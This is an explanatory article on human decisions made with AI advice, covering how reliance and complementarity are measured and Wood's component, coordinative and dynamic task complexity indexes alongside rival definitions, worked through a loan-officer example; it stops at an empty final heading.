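# Task complexity in human decisions made with AI assistance

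## How people decide with AI advice, and how it is measured

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system recommends an answer and a person makes the final choice. For example, a radiologist reads a scan next to a program's suggested diagnosis, or a loan officer sees a forecast that an applicant will default but may approve the loan anyway. Task complexity is how much the structure of such a task demands of whoever does it. Scholars of work and organisations were debating what makes a task complex decades before anyone took advice from an AI, and they still disagree. Researchers also have to do more than count right answers to judge whether a person has used advice well.

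### The typical experiment

Most of the evidence comes from online experiments with similar designs. Participants work through a series of cases for which the researchers already know the correct answer, such as whether a hotel review is genuine, whether a defendant will reoffend, or which of four statements strengthens an argument. Each case comes with an AI recommendation, sometimes with an explanation, and the participant makes the decision. Many studies add a small bonus for each correct decision to motivate participants.

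In the concurrent version of the experiment, participants see the case and the AI's recommendation together. In the two-stage version, they first decide alone, then see the recommendation and keep or change their decision. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, borrowed the two-stage procedure from older research on advice between humans. They used it because, without the first decision, researchers cannot tell whether a participant who ends up agreeing with the AI was persuaded by the advice or already held that answer.

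The two-stage version is now the most common. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on the subject and found that 20 used it and four used the concurrent version (a few ran both). *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) points out that people may stick to their first guess, and that many real workplaces never ask for one. Committing to an answer first may also make people think harder. An earlier experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen found much higher accuracy when participants had to do so. Two-stage results may therefore overstate how well people use advice at work.

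In seven of the 22 experiments in the review, the researchers simulated the AI by writing the recommendations themselves and choosing how many would be wrong. Researchers can also change the error rate of a real model's advice by selecting which cases to show. Schemmer and colleagues trained a text classifier that was right about 86% of hotel reviews, then picked reviews so that half of the advice people saw was wrong. Because researchers set the error rate in these studies, it is weak evidence of what AI can do.

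### Six measures, worked through ten decisions

Reliance is how far a person's decisions follow the AI's advice. Suppose that in a two-stage experiment, two loan officers, Ana and Ben, decide whether each of the same ten applicants will repay. The AI is right about seven of them. Ana and Ben make identical first decisions, and five of those are right.

| Case | AI's advice | First decision (both) | Ana's final decision | Ben's final decision |
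|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | right | right | right | right |
| 4, 5 | right | wrong | switches, right | switches, right |
| 6 | right | wrong | switches, right | keeps, wrong |
| 7 | right | wrong | keeps, wrong | keeps, wrong |
| 8 | wrong | right | keeps, right | switches, wrong |
| 9 | wrong | right | keeps, right | keeps, right |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Both officers first disagree with the AI on six cases, numbers 4 to 9, and each switches on three of them. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) sets out the six usual measures side by side. Here they are with Ana's and Ben's scores.

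| Measure | Formula | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct final decisions ÷ all decisions | 8/10 = 0.80 | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| Agreement fraction | final decisions that match the AI's advice ÷ all decisions | 7/10 = 0.70 | 7/10 = 0.70 |
| Switch fraction | switches to the AI's answer ÷ cases of initial disagreement | 3/6 = 0.50 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| Accuracy with disagreement | correct final decisions in cases of initial disagreement ÷ cases of initial disagreement | 5/6 = 0.83 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
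| Relative positive AI reliance | switches from a wrong answer to right advice ÷ cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI right | 3/4 = 0.75 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Relative positive self-reliance | right answers kept against wrong advice ÷ cases where the person was right at first and the AI wrong | 2/2 = 1.00 | 1/2 = 0.50 |

Ana and Ben follow the AI equally often, so they have the same agreement and switch fractions. But Ana follows it mostly when it is right, and she ends with two more correct decisions than Ben.

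Schemmer and colleagues introduced relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, which researchers read as a pair. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) describes low relative AI reliance as a sign of under-reliance and low relative self-reliance as a sign of over-reliance. Accuracy with disagreement is a single measure of how people do when they and the AI disagree. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, favour it because it depends less than plain accuracy on people's initial performance. When a task has more than two options, it also includes cases where the person and the AI give different wrong answers, which the paired measures leave out.

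Real groups, like Ana and Ben, can differ in ways that agreement alone doesn't show. A study by He and colleagues gave 249 people logical reasoning questions with advice set to be correct on four of every six. After the first six questions, participants guessed their own score. Those who guessed too low had nearly the same agreement fraction as those who guessed correctly (0.70 and 0.69), but higher accuracy (0.72 and 0.61) and higher relative self-reliance (0.67 and 0.41). Part of that gap comes from grouping people by their guesses, since high scorers have more room to guess too low. The self-reliance figures are also rough, because each person saw only two pieces of wrong advice in those six questions.

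The paired measures can also reveal an effect that accuracy misses. In the hotel-review experiment, with 199 people in the analysis, Schemmer and colleagues showed half of them the words that had influenced the classifier's prediction. Relative AI reliance was about 30% without the highlighted words and 39% with them, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance was similar in the two groups, at 72% without the highlighting and 69% with it, and final accuracy did not differ significantly. The highlighted words seem to have helped people accept good advice they would otherwise have rejected, without making them noticeably more likely to accept bad advice.

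### Over-reliance, under-reliance and complementarity

Over-reliance is following advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting advice that is right. Appropriate reliance is avoiding both. Studies differ on how to count cases like case 10, where Ana, Ben and the AI were all wrong from the start. Ma and colleagues count such a case as over-reliance, because the final decision matches wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues leave it out, because the AI changed nobody's mind. Ana therefore over-relies on one of three wrong recommendations by the first method and none of two by the second. Ben over-relies on two of three by the first and one of two by the second. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of their 22 studies used the first method and ten used the second. The other two sorted all eight combinations of first decision, advice and final decision by whether the outcome was beneficial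 or detrimental. Over-reliance percentages from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

Complementarity means that a person and an AI together decide better than either does alone. Schemmer and colleagues write the condition as P(human and AI) > max(P(human), P(AI)), where P is performance. Both officers scored 0.50 alone, and the AI scored 0.70. With the AI's advice, Ana scored 0.80, which meets the condition. The advice also improved Ben's decisions, but his score of 0.60 fails the condition because the bank would have done better to let the AI decide. Schoeffer and colleagues require only that the final decisions beat the AI's own, which is equivalent whenever the AI is the stronger of the two.

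### Why following advice and deciding well are different things

Suppose an AI is right on seven of ten yes-or-no decisions, and a person's final answers match its recommendations on seven. Schoeffer and colleagues show that the person's accuracy can be 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%, depending on which three recommendations they override. Someone who can't tell good advice from bad and overrides three at random would average 58%, close to Ben's 60%.

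The same arithmetic limits how often a person can override the AI and still improve on its accuracy. Every override either corrects a mistake by the AI or replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. If the AI is wrong on 30 of 100 cases, a person who overrides it 60 times makes at least 30 correct answers wrong and can at best match the AI's accuracy. Anyone who follows this AI less than 40% of the time therefore cannot achieve complementarity. With an AI that is right on 90% of cases, the threshold rises to 80%.

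A change that makes people follow a fairly accurate AI more often will tend to raise accuracy even if they judge its advice no better. Two changes can also produce the same gain in accuracy while one makes people override the AI more and the other makes them override it less. In a recent experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to the advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the experiment detected no difference between how much explanations pushed people towards the AI when it was wrong and when it was right. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them.

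There is a further difficulty with scoring each decision as appropriate or not. A person at the moment of deciding cannot know whether the advice is right. At best they can judge how likely it is. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build their definition on that fact. Their reliance level is a probability:

reliance level = Pr(final decision = AI's answer, given that the AI's answer differs from the person's own)

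In a two-stage experiment with two options, the switch fraction estimates a person's level of reliance on the AI. The appropriate level is the one a perfectly rational decision-maker would show. Such a person sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and always picks the one with the higher expected payoff. Reliance above this level is over-reliance, and reliance below it is under-reliance.

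The framework then splits a person's shortfall into two losses, using four scores:

- R₀, the baseline: the better of always following the AI and always following the person
- R, the benchmark: the rational decision-maker's score
- Rₘ: the score of a rational decision-maker who must follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did
- B: the real person's score

The reliance loss, (R − Rₘ) ÷ (R − R₀), is the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom. The discrimination loss, (Rₘ − B) ÷ (R − R₀), is the loss from following it in the wrong cases.

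Suppose a perfect reasoner could tell from the details of the ten loan applications who was right each time. The baseline is 0.7, and the benchmark is 0.9 because both available answers are wrong on case 10. Reaching the benchmark requires siding with the AI in four of the six disagreements, a reliance level of 0.67, so Ana and Ben, at 0.50, both under-rely. A perfect reasoner who could switch to the AI's answer only three times would score 0.8. Dividing the shortfall by the 0.2 gap between benchmark and baseline gives both Ana and Ben a reliance loss of (0.9 − 0.8) ÷ 0.2 = 0.5. Ana scored 0.8 and has no other loss. Ben scored 0.6, which adds a discrimination loss of (0.8 − 0.6) ÷ 0.2 = 1, so urging him to trust the AI more would address the smaller of his two losses.

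The benchmark is harder to estimate with real data because most cases are unique, and treating their observed outcomes as certain overstates how well the imaginary reasoner would do. Guo and colleagues used this overestimate and checked their conclusions against a stricter benchmark that groups similar cases.

Their re-analysis of published experiments changed the interpretation of two of them. In one, Gagan Bansal and colleagues had given people law-school admission questions with AI advice, found that explanations brought no improvement, and suspected over-reliance. The re-analysis found that people did follow the AI more often than they should have, but that this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In the other, a hotel-review study by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, the AI was so much better than the participants that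 even a perfect reasoner would have gained little from hearing the human's opinion, so the experiment could hardly have found complementarity whatever its participants did.

### Real decisions and proxy tasks

All the measures so far apply when people make the decision themselves. Some studies instead use a proxy task, in which participants see the AI's explanation and predict its answer. The reasoning is that people who can predict an AI's answers understand the AI, and will therefore use it well.

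Buçinca and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested that reasoning by running both kinds of task on the same material. Participants saw 24 pictures of meals, and the question was whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on the plate. A simulated AI was set to be right 75% of the time. It gave either an inductive explanation, which showed four other meals it classed as similar, or a deductive one, which listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

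In the proxy task, 183 people were told the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. They were correct 64% of the time with both inductive and deductive explanations, and 62% said they would rather work with the inductive AI. In the real task, a different group of 102 people judged the meals themselves, 65 of them with explanations. This time 63% preferred the deductive AI, and people also trusted it more, rating it 3.68 against 3.44 on a five-point scale. Yet the AI they preferred left them with more errors. When the AI was wrong, people reached the right answer 48% of the time with deductive explanations and 63% with inductive ones.

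The groups were small, but Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. They suspect that effort is the cause. People have to study the explanation to do the proxy task, but when they make a real decision they can skip it and take the advice. In a follow-up consistent with this account, 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, which forces some attention onto the explanation. Eight of them preferred the inductive kind, as people had in the proxy task.

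The result also bears on questionnaires about trust. Trust is an attitude and can differ from reliance, which is behaviour. A client may distrust a bank's adviser but still follow the advice because it seems the best on offer. The most useful evidence on how complexity affects decisions comes from studies in which people make the decisions themselves and researchers record their final answers, and preferably their first ones too.

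If effort decides whether people examine advice or just accept it, the demands of the task should matter a great deal. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers who measure reliance often don't account for task difficulty. In 1986, Robert Wood proposed defining a task's complexity by the acts it requires and the pieces of information those acts use. A loan application with thirty figures may take much more work to assess than one with three. As a case becomes more complex, what happens to how often people follow the advice, and to how well they choose when to follow it?

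## Wood's three kinds of task complexity

To answer that question, a researcher first has to measure how much more complex one case is than another. Wood (1986), in *Task complexity*, proposed a way to do this for any task, with or without a computer.

### Describing the task without the person

Psychologists knew that people behave differently on different tasks, but had no agreed way to describe how the tasks differed. Hackman, in *Toward Understanding the Role of Tasks in Behavioral Research*, had complained that the field knew relatively little about the nature of tasks and could not define or describe them well. The complaint still applies to research on AI advice. Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2023), in *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle*, note that one research team chose its decision task because there were plenty of data sets on the subject, and another because earlier studies had used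 it. Neither reason helps a reader judge whether a result about loans should hold for medical scans.

*Missing the Wood for the Wrong Trees* (Beckmann and Goode, 2017), a paper on computer-simulated problems, restates Wood's four ways to define a task. A definition can start from the material, such as the figures in a loan file, or from what someone must do to reach a given standard, such as comparing an applicant's debts with their income. It can also start from what people typically do with the file, or from the abilities they need to handle it.

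Beckmann and Goode reject definitions based on typical behaviour or ability as circular. Defining complex problem solving as whatever people do when they solve complex problems doesn't help anyone identify which problems are complex. Measuring complexity by errors is also circular. If a bank called a loan application complex whenever its officers made many mistakes on it, "officers make more mistakes on complex applications" would be true by definition. The same application would also become simpler as the staff gained experience, although nothing in the file had changed.

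Wood therefore defines a task's complexity by its material and the behaviour it requires. The same task is equally complex for an officer in her first week and a colleague with twenty years' experience, even if the new officer finds it much harder.

### Products, required acts and information cues

Wood divides every task into three parts. The first is the product, a result with attributes such as quantity, quality and cost, which an observer can identify separately from the behaviour that created it. A loan officer's product is a decision on the application, and a decision with written reasons is a different product from a simple yes or no.

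A required act is a pattern of behaviour that has an identifiable purpose and is needed for the product, such as assessing whether an applicant can afford the repayments. It is part of the task regardless of who performs it. An information cue is a piece of information that a person can use to make a judgement while doing the task. *Cyber-Human System for Remote Collaborators* (2020), which models one person guiding another's manual work from a distance, repeats Wood's wording in describing cues as facts about "the attributes of stimulus objects". An applicant's income is one such fact.

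Whether a fact is a cue depends on the task. A loan applicant's postal address is a cue for the clerk who posts the decision, but not for the officer judging the risk of default. Beckmann and Goode make the same point about simulated systems, where a variable that matters to someone working out how the system is built may be irrelevant to someone who only has to control it. A loan file with thirty figures may therefore contain fewer than thirty cues. Researchers have to work out which figures the required acts use, and they may disagree.

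### Component complexity

Component complexity depends on how many distinct acts a task requires and how many distinct cues those acts use. Wood's index is a sum:

TC₁ = Σⱼ Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ

- TC₁ is the component complexity of the task.
- Wᵢⱼ is the number of distinct cues that act i in subtask j uses.
- Σᵢ adds these numbers over all the distinct acts in a subtask.
- Σⱼ adds the results over all the subtasks, the parts of the task that have acts of their own. A task without such parts has just one subtask.

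Take a simple loan decision with three acts.

| Act | Cues | Number of cues | Acts it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess ability to repay | income, debt | 2 | none |
| Assess credit history | missed payments, age of oldest account, recent applications for credit | 3 | none |
| Approve or refuse | the bank's policy limit | 1 | both assessments |

Component complexity is 2 + 3 + 1 = 6. If the officer also had to set an interest rate for approved loans, that would be a second subtask, and its cues would be added to the total.

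Component complexity counts only distinct acts and cues. An officer who handles ten applications in the same way does ten times the work but performs the same three acts, so component complexity stays at 6. Redundant cues don't increase it either. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), which applies Wood's method to factory decisions, describes the rule as counting a cue only once if it repeats another or follows from others. If the loan file also gives the ratio of debt to income, the total is still 6 because the officer could work the ratio out from two figures already counted, though having it printed probably makes the decision easier.

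Two different acts can need the same cue. Suppose the policy limit is a multiple of income, so that the officer has to look at income again in the final act. The total is then 7 if cues are summed act by act, or 6 if each cue is counted once for the whole task. Figliè and colleagues sum act by act. One of their tasks has four distinct cues, two acts and a component complexity of 7, which is possible only if three of the cues count in both acts. This fits the formula, where W is the number of cues for each act, but it fits less well with a rule that repeated cues count once. That rule seems to apply only within an act.

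Other authors simplify the index in different ways. *Towards a dynamic theory of enacted complexity* (Goh and Pentland, 2018) describes component complexity as the number of distinct acts, which is 3 for this loan. Salimzadeh and colleagues use the number of distinct cues, which is 6, and treat the number of steps as coordinative complexity instead.

### Coordinative complexity

Coordinative complexity is how far the acts depend on one another. The index is the number of precedence relations, the cases in which one act has to come before another:

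TC₂ = Σᵢ rᵢ

Here rᵢ is the number of acts that act i directly depends on, and the sum runs over all acts in the task. In the loan decision, the officer can do the two assessments in either order, so each has an r of 0. The final act needs the results of both, so its r is 2, and coordinative complexity is 0 + 0 + 2 = 2. If the bank required officers to assess credit history before ability to repay, the total would rise to 3, even though the cues would stay the same.

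Because the two indexes are separate, tasks with the same amount of information can have different structures. If an officer weighs six cues together in a single act, the task has a component complexity of 6 and a coordinative complexity of 0. If the officer checks the cues in six acts, each of which depends on the one before, component complexity is still 6 but coordinative complexity is 5. The six-act task is therefore more complex by Wood's indexes, though many people would find it easier because they would think about only one cue at a time. Beckmann and Goode, by contrast, define complexity by the number of cues a person must process in parallel, which makes the single-act task more complex.

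Coordinative complexity is also broader than its index. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024) describes it as the relationships and interdependencies between the parts of a task, and adds that a highly coordinative task often requires people to schedule work or share out resources. Counting precedence relations captures only part of this. Each relation adds 1, whether the later act depends on a single yes or no from the earlier one or on a detailed judgement that the officer must keep in mind.

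### Dynamic complexity

Some tasks change while people are doing them. Dynamic complexity is the amount of change in the other two kinds between one point in time and the next, which gives an index of this form:

TC₃ = Σₜ ( |TC₁(t+1) − TC₁(t)| + |TC₂(t+1) − TC₂(t)| )

The letter t stands for a period of the task, and the vertical bars mean that only the size of a change matters, not its direction. A task that stays the same scores 0.

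Suppose interest rates jump after the officer has read the file, and the bank orders an extra check before any decision. The officer must now judge whether the applicant could still afford the loan, using two new cues, the higher monthly payment and the applicant's living costs. Component complexity rises from 6 to 8 and coordinative complexity from 2 to 3, so dynamic complexity is 2 + 1 = 3. If the bank then withdrew the order before the officer had finished, dynamic complexity would reach 6, even though the task would end with the same acts and cues it began with. This seems right because the officer would have had to adjust twice.

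Other changes are harder to classify. The applicant might phone to say that their overtime has ended and their income is lower than the file shows. The officer has to redo an assessment, but the acts and cues are the same as before, so the index stays at 0. Salimzadeh and colleagues still count a changed value as dynamic complexity. Or the rise in interest rates might require no new check but make a given amount of debt more dangerous than it was an hour earlier. This fits Figliè and colleagues' description of dynamic complexity as change in the relationship between cues and products, but the index doesn't capture it because it depends only on the number of cues and precedence relations.

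### The weighted total

Wood combined the three kinds in a weighted sum:

TC = α·TC₁ + β·TC₂ + γ·TC₃

The weights α, β and γ set how much one unit of each kind of complexity adds to the total. Some weighting is unavoidable because cues, precedence relations and changes have no common unit.

Researchers who use Wood's 1986 paper disagree about what weights it implies for the three kinds of complexity. Figliè and colleagues give component complexity a weight of 1 and coordinative complexity a weight of 2, and attribute both numbers to Wood. With these weights, the original loan decision scores 6 + (2 × 2) = 10. Salimzadeh and colleagues say it is not evident how the three kinds relate to one another, and they report each separately. *Automated Generation of Complexity-Validated Decision Scenarios Using Large Language Models* (2026) uses another scheme, in which each act adds half a point.

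The linear form of the sum is also open to question. Goh and Pentland, following earlier work by Hærem and colleagues, argue that complexity should grow exponentially with the number of acts, because each new act can make many new sequences possible.

Wood illustrated the calculation with two tasks, one relatively simple and one relatively complex. Figliè and colleagues applied it to three decisions about a simulated factory, and their scores give an idea of the range the method can produce.

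| Task | Distinct cues | Acts | Component | Coordinative | Total (weights 1 and 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the day in May when the factory used most energy | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Choose the best and second-best cutting machine for an automatic power-down feature | 4 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 9 |
| Send three specialist crews to three different machines | 16 | 5 | 19 | 6 | 31 |

In the power-down task, people had to compare how long machines sat idle and how much energy they drew while idle, then combine the two. In the crew task, no two chosen machines could come from the same family, so each choice restricted the others. Someone who picked the best machine for the maintenance crew might have to revise the pick for the quality crew.

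The counts still involve judgement. The crew task's instructions list sixteen indicators to check, but only fourteen are different, because the utilisation rate and the number of good cycles each appear on two crews' lists. Figliè and colleagues record sixteen distinct cues. They may have counted the two repeats or included other cues, such as the machine's family.

### Adding an AI recommendation

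Suppose the bank installs an AI system that recommends approving or refusing each loan, and requires its officers to read the recommendation before they decide. Reviewing the recommendation is a new act with one new cue, and it must come before the final decision. Component complexity rises from 6 to 7 and coordinative complexity from 2 to 3. With weights of 1 and 2, total complexity rises from 10 to 13. Salimzadeh and colleagues treat advice the same way. In their worked example, where someone predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, the model's prediction is an extra cue and reviewing it is a required act. They also count explanations as cues, because people have to process them along with the prediction.

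In Wood's account, advice can make a task more complex. This seems odd, since banks buy AI advice systems to make decisions easier, and it may be a flaw in the account.

There is a good case for counting an AI recommendation as added complexity. An officer who does both assessments and then reads the recommendation has done everything she did before and one thing more. If the recommendation conflicts with her own view, she also has to work out which to trust. The recommendation may still make the decision easier, because it may be the most informative cue she has. But component complexity doesn't depend on how informative a cue is, so a recommendation adds 1 whether the system is right 99% of the time or half the time. Wood did not set out to measure ease, which depends on how much a cue helps a particular person.

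The argument works only if the officer still does everything she did before. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* takes the opposite view, that AI support can reduce complexity when the work consists of gathering and analysing information. Both views can be right, because AI can add a cue or replace existing ones. A system might condense the three facts about credit history into one score, or the officer might stop making her own assessments and only check that the recommended loan is within the policy limit.

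| How the officer decides | Component | Coordinative |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 | 2 |
| Both assessments, then the AI's recommendation | 2 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 7 | 3 |
| An AI score in place of the three credit-history cues | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 | 2 |
| The AI's recommendation and the policy limit only | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 |

The experimental procedure also affects complexity. In a two-stage experiment, an officer who makes both assessments uses the same seven cues as in the concurrent version. But her first decision depends on two assessments, the recommendation comes only after that decision, and her final decision depends on both the first decision and the recommendation. Coordinative complexity is therefore 5, compared with 3 in the concurrent version. By Wood's count, people in the two kinds of experiment are doing different tasks, even when the loan files and advice are identical.

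The acts that the product requires determine which row of the table describes the "real" task. If the bank wants a decision that the officer has checked herself, both assessments are required and advice adds complexity. If the bank will accept any decision, the assessments are optional. Figliè and colleagues, drawing on work by Gill and Hicks, call this freedom discretion. Their example is a shopper who can't choose between two similar pairs of headphones and flips a coin instead of reading a detailed comparison. They recommend that experimenters limit discretion where they can, so that participants face the intended complexity.

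Of the 64 people who worked on the factory tasks with a chatbot, 29 copied some of the task's wording into the chat at least once, which spared them from putting the question in their own words. They finished about 59 seconds faster on average than the others, with no significant difference in accuracy. Because participants chose whether to copy, other differences between the groups may explain the gap in time.

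The higher count correctly describes careful work with advice, but it may not describe what a hurried officer does. An officer who copies the AI's recommendation and checks only the policy limit reduces component complexity from 7 to 2. If the credit history contained ten cues instead of three, copying would reduce it from 14 to 2. Buçinca and colleagues suspected that people skip an AI's explanations when nothing forces them to study them. If people skip their own assessments for the same reason, doing so saves them more work as the file becomes more complex, but leaves them less able to notice that the advice is wrong.

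### What Wood predicted about performance

Wood expected task complexity to have an important influence on performance. The acts and cues a task requires determine how much knowledge and skill it calls for, so a person whose knowledge and skill stay the same should do worse as complexity rises. The 1986 paper discusses this link only briefly. It is theoretical, with two calculated examples, and does not test the prediction.

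A fair test needs people to perform the acts the researcher has counted, but experienced people may not. Beckmann and Goode point out that people with relevant knowledge can group several cues and treat them as one. A veteran loan officer may see missed payments, a young account and a string of recent applications as a single familiar pattern, while a beginner weighs three separate facts. When people do better than a task's complexity would suggest, Beckmann and Goode see a possible sign that those people did not follow the expected steps. That is sensible, but it makes the prediction harder to refute, because a researcher can explain away any surprisingly good result by saying that people must have done a different task.

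In the recent factory experiment, Figliè and colleagues gave the three tasks to 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries. About half found their information on a dashboard of charts, and the others asked a chatbot built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The managers took longer and reported more mental effort each time the complexity score rose, from 3 to 9 to 31. They also became less accurate, mostly between the power-down task and the crew task. Figliè and colleagues suggest that people can handle extra complexity up to a point by spending more time, and that accuracy falls sharply only beyond it.

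The results agree with Wood's prediction, though they are a loose test of it. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, from least to most complex, so tiredness could explain some of the decline, although practice would have had the opposite effect. Only the energy question has one right answer. Figliè and colleagues had to devise a scoring rule for the other two tasks, and they accept that some low-scoring answers may have been reasonable. Component and coordinative complexity also rose together while dynamic complexity stayed at zero, so these data can't show whether the extra cues or the extra dependencies caused the decline.

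Goh and Pentland cite a review by Hærem and colleagues of more than 700 studies that refer to Wood's paper or to Donald Campbell's rival account from 1988. Only one of those studies measured all three of Wood's kinds of complexity. The most common approach was to count only the required acts.

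## Rival definitions of a complex task

Counting acts and cues gives odd results for some tasks. Adding up fifty unrelated numbers involves fifty cues, while a chess problem with five pieces may involve only five, yet most people would call the chess problem more complex. Some rival definitions add features that Wood's indexes leave out, such as uncertainty about the result. Others count only the information a person has to keep in mind at once.

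### Paths, outcomes and uncertainty

In 1988, Campbell traced complexity to four attributes of a task. A path is a way of reaching a result, and an outcome is a result the person wants.

- Multiple paths: there are several possible ways to reach an outcome, and the person has to find a good one.
- Multiple outcomes: the person has to satisfy several aims at once.
- Conflicting interdependence: achieving one outcome makes another harder to achieve.
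- Uncertain links: a path leads to an outcome only with some probability.

A bank that wants its loan officers to lend more and lose less money is asking for two outcomes that conflict, because approving more applicants usually means accepting riskier ones. The link between a decision and its outcome is also uncertain, since an applicant with an excellent file may still default.

These attributes can distinguish tasks that score the same on Wood's indexes. Suppose loan officers at two banks use the same form and perform the same three acts. One bank lends to teachers, who nearly always repay, and the other to new restaurants, half of which fail. Component complexity is 6 at both banks, but by Campbell's account the officers lending to restaurants have the more complex task.

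Each attribute can be present or absent, which gives 16 combinations. Campbell grouped the complex ones into four families. Problem tasks have many paths to one outcome, decision tasks have several outcomes to satisfy, judgement tasks involve conflicting or uncertain information, and fuzzy tasks combine many paths with many outcomes. Predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, a common task in experiments on AI advice, is a judgement task. Much of its complexity in Campbell's sense comes from uncertainty, so a researcher who measures it with Wood's indexes will miss much of that complexity.

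Goh and Pentland note that researchers have rarely turned Campbell's additions into measures. *Automated Generation of Complexity-Validated Decision Scenarios Using Large Language Models* is a recent exception. Its scoring rules give a task 3 points for multiple paths, 3 for multiple outcomes and 4 for conflict. Each of these can add up to 3 more points as the number of paths, outcomes or conflicts grows. High uncertainty adds 5 points and limited uncertainty 3, so scores can range from 0 to 24. The researchers chose these weights in pilot work to spread the scores well across simple, moderate and complex scenarios. Campbell's theory does not explain why conflict should add 4 points and multiple paths 3.

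### A longer list of features

Peng Liu and Zhizhong Li reviewed the competing definitions in 2012 and, according to a summary by Figliè and colleagues, found three general views. The structural view defines complexity by the number of elements in a task and how they are arranged. The resource view defines it by how much mental capacity the task takes up. On the interaction view, complexity arises between the task, the environment and the person doing it, so the same loan file may be more complex for a beginner in a noisy branch than for a veteran in a quiet one.

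Liu and Li also proposed ten dimensions of complexity.

| Dimension | What it covers | Example in a loan decision |
|---|---|---|
| Size | number of parts | thirty figures in the file, not three |
| Variety | number of different kinds of part | bank statements, references and a property survey |
| Ambiguity | unclear or incomplete parts | the form doesn't say whether income is before tax |
| Relationships | dependence between parts | the affordable amount depends on the interest rate |
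| Variability | parts that change | interest rates move while the officer is deciding |
| Unreliability | inaccurate or misleading information | the applicant has overstated their income |
| Novelty | irregular or non-routine events | the applicant's employer closes that morning |
| Incongruity | parts that don't match | two credit agencies give very different scores |
| Action complexity | mental and physical demands of the actions | the officer calculates repayments by hand |
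| Temporal demand | time pressure, or several things to do at once | the decision is due in five minutes |

Size, relationships and variability correspond roughly to Wood's three kinds of complexity. Ambiguity, unreliability and incongruity concern the quality of the information, which Wood's indexes don't measure. Temporal demand is the most doubtful item, because a deadline makes a decision harder without changing anything in the file. Adding a countdown clock to an experiment therefore raises complexity by Liu and Li's list but not by Wood's indexes.

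Because the list is broad, two tasks can reach the same total for unrelated reasons. If people followed AI advice more often on high-scoring loan files, researchers could not tell from the total alone whether the deadlines or the unreliable figures were responsible.

Short lists, by contrast, can classify hard tasks as simple. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) sorts earlier studies with a rubric of four yes-or-no items: knowledge requirements, goals and success criteria, interdependence, and resources and context. A task counts as complex if it scores yes on at least three. A task scores yes on interdependence if it has critical dependencies, so that one failed element ruins the whole. A hard chess problem would probably count as simple, because its goal is clear and everything the player needs is on the board.

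### Freedom in how to do the task

In Campbell's account, having several paths adds to complexity because the person must find a good one. Grandon Gill and Richard Hicks pointed out in 2006 that this freedom can also let a person avoid complexity. They treated discretion, the freedom to do a task in several workable ways, as one of the main elements of complexity. The others are the task itself and the problem space, the set of situations and moves a person can go through on the way to the goal. Figliè and colleagues illustrate discretion with a shopper choosing headphones, who can toss a coin instead of comparing them in detail.

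Campbell's account is compatible with that of Gill and Hicks, because the proportion of ways of doing a task that succeed matters more than how many ways there are. When most of them fail, as in a chess problem, having many means a long search, but when nearly all of them succeed, the person can choose the easiest.

Hærem and colleagues (2015), in *Task Complexity: Extending a Core Concept*, measure a task's complexity by the number of paths through it. They represent the task as a network of acts and information cues, with arrows from each act to those that can follow it. A path is one complete sequence from start to finish. In the simple loan decision, officers can assess ability to repay before or after credit history, so there are two paths. Three assessments that can be done in any order before the final decision would give 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 paths, and five would give 120. The number of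 paths grows factorially, while each new assessment adds only one precedence relation to Wood's coordinative index.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. When officers must assess credit history first, coordinative complexity rises from 2 to 3, but the number of paths falls from 2 to 1. Goh and Pentland report that the path-based definition matches Wood's in limiting cases, such as a task with a single actor. But given how they describe counting paths, the two definitions can't match for every task that one person does alone.

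Hærem and colleagues also treat the actor as part of each act. In an operating theatre, it matters whether a doctor or a nurse performs a step, and a step that either could perform creates extra paths. The idea extends to AI advice. If a bank lets either the officer or an AI system carry out each of the two loan assessments, there are four ways to divide the work and two orders to do it in, so the number of paths rises from two to eight.

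A researcher can count the paths in the official procedure or the paths that people actually take. Watching 200 loan officers will probably reveal more paths than watching 20, although the task is the same. Counting actual behaviour also brings back the circularity that Wood tried to avoid. Hærem and colleagues allow complexity to be treated as either a cause or a result, and suggest comparing the observed version of a task with the ideal one. For an experiment on AI advice, counting the paths in the official procedure is the safer way to measure what the experimenter changed.

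Pentland, a co-author of the 2015 paper, later objected with Goh that it still describes snapshots of a process and doesn't explain how complexity changes. They followed a video-game project for 15 months and built networks from 2,428 logged tasks, tracking how the networks changed as the team added and dropped activities. Danner-Schröder and Ostermann (2022), in *Towards a processual understanding of task complexity*, likewise treat complexity as something people construct in practice. This matters for a long project whose steps nobody can list in advance, but much less for a loan decision that takes three minutes.

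### What a person has to hold in mind at once

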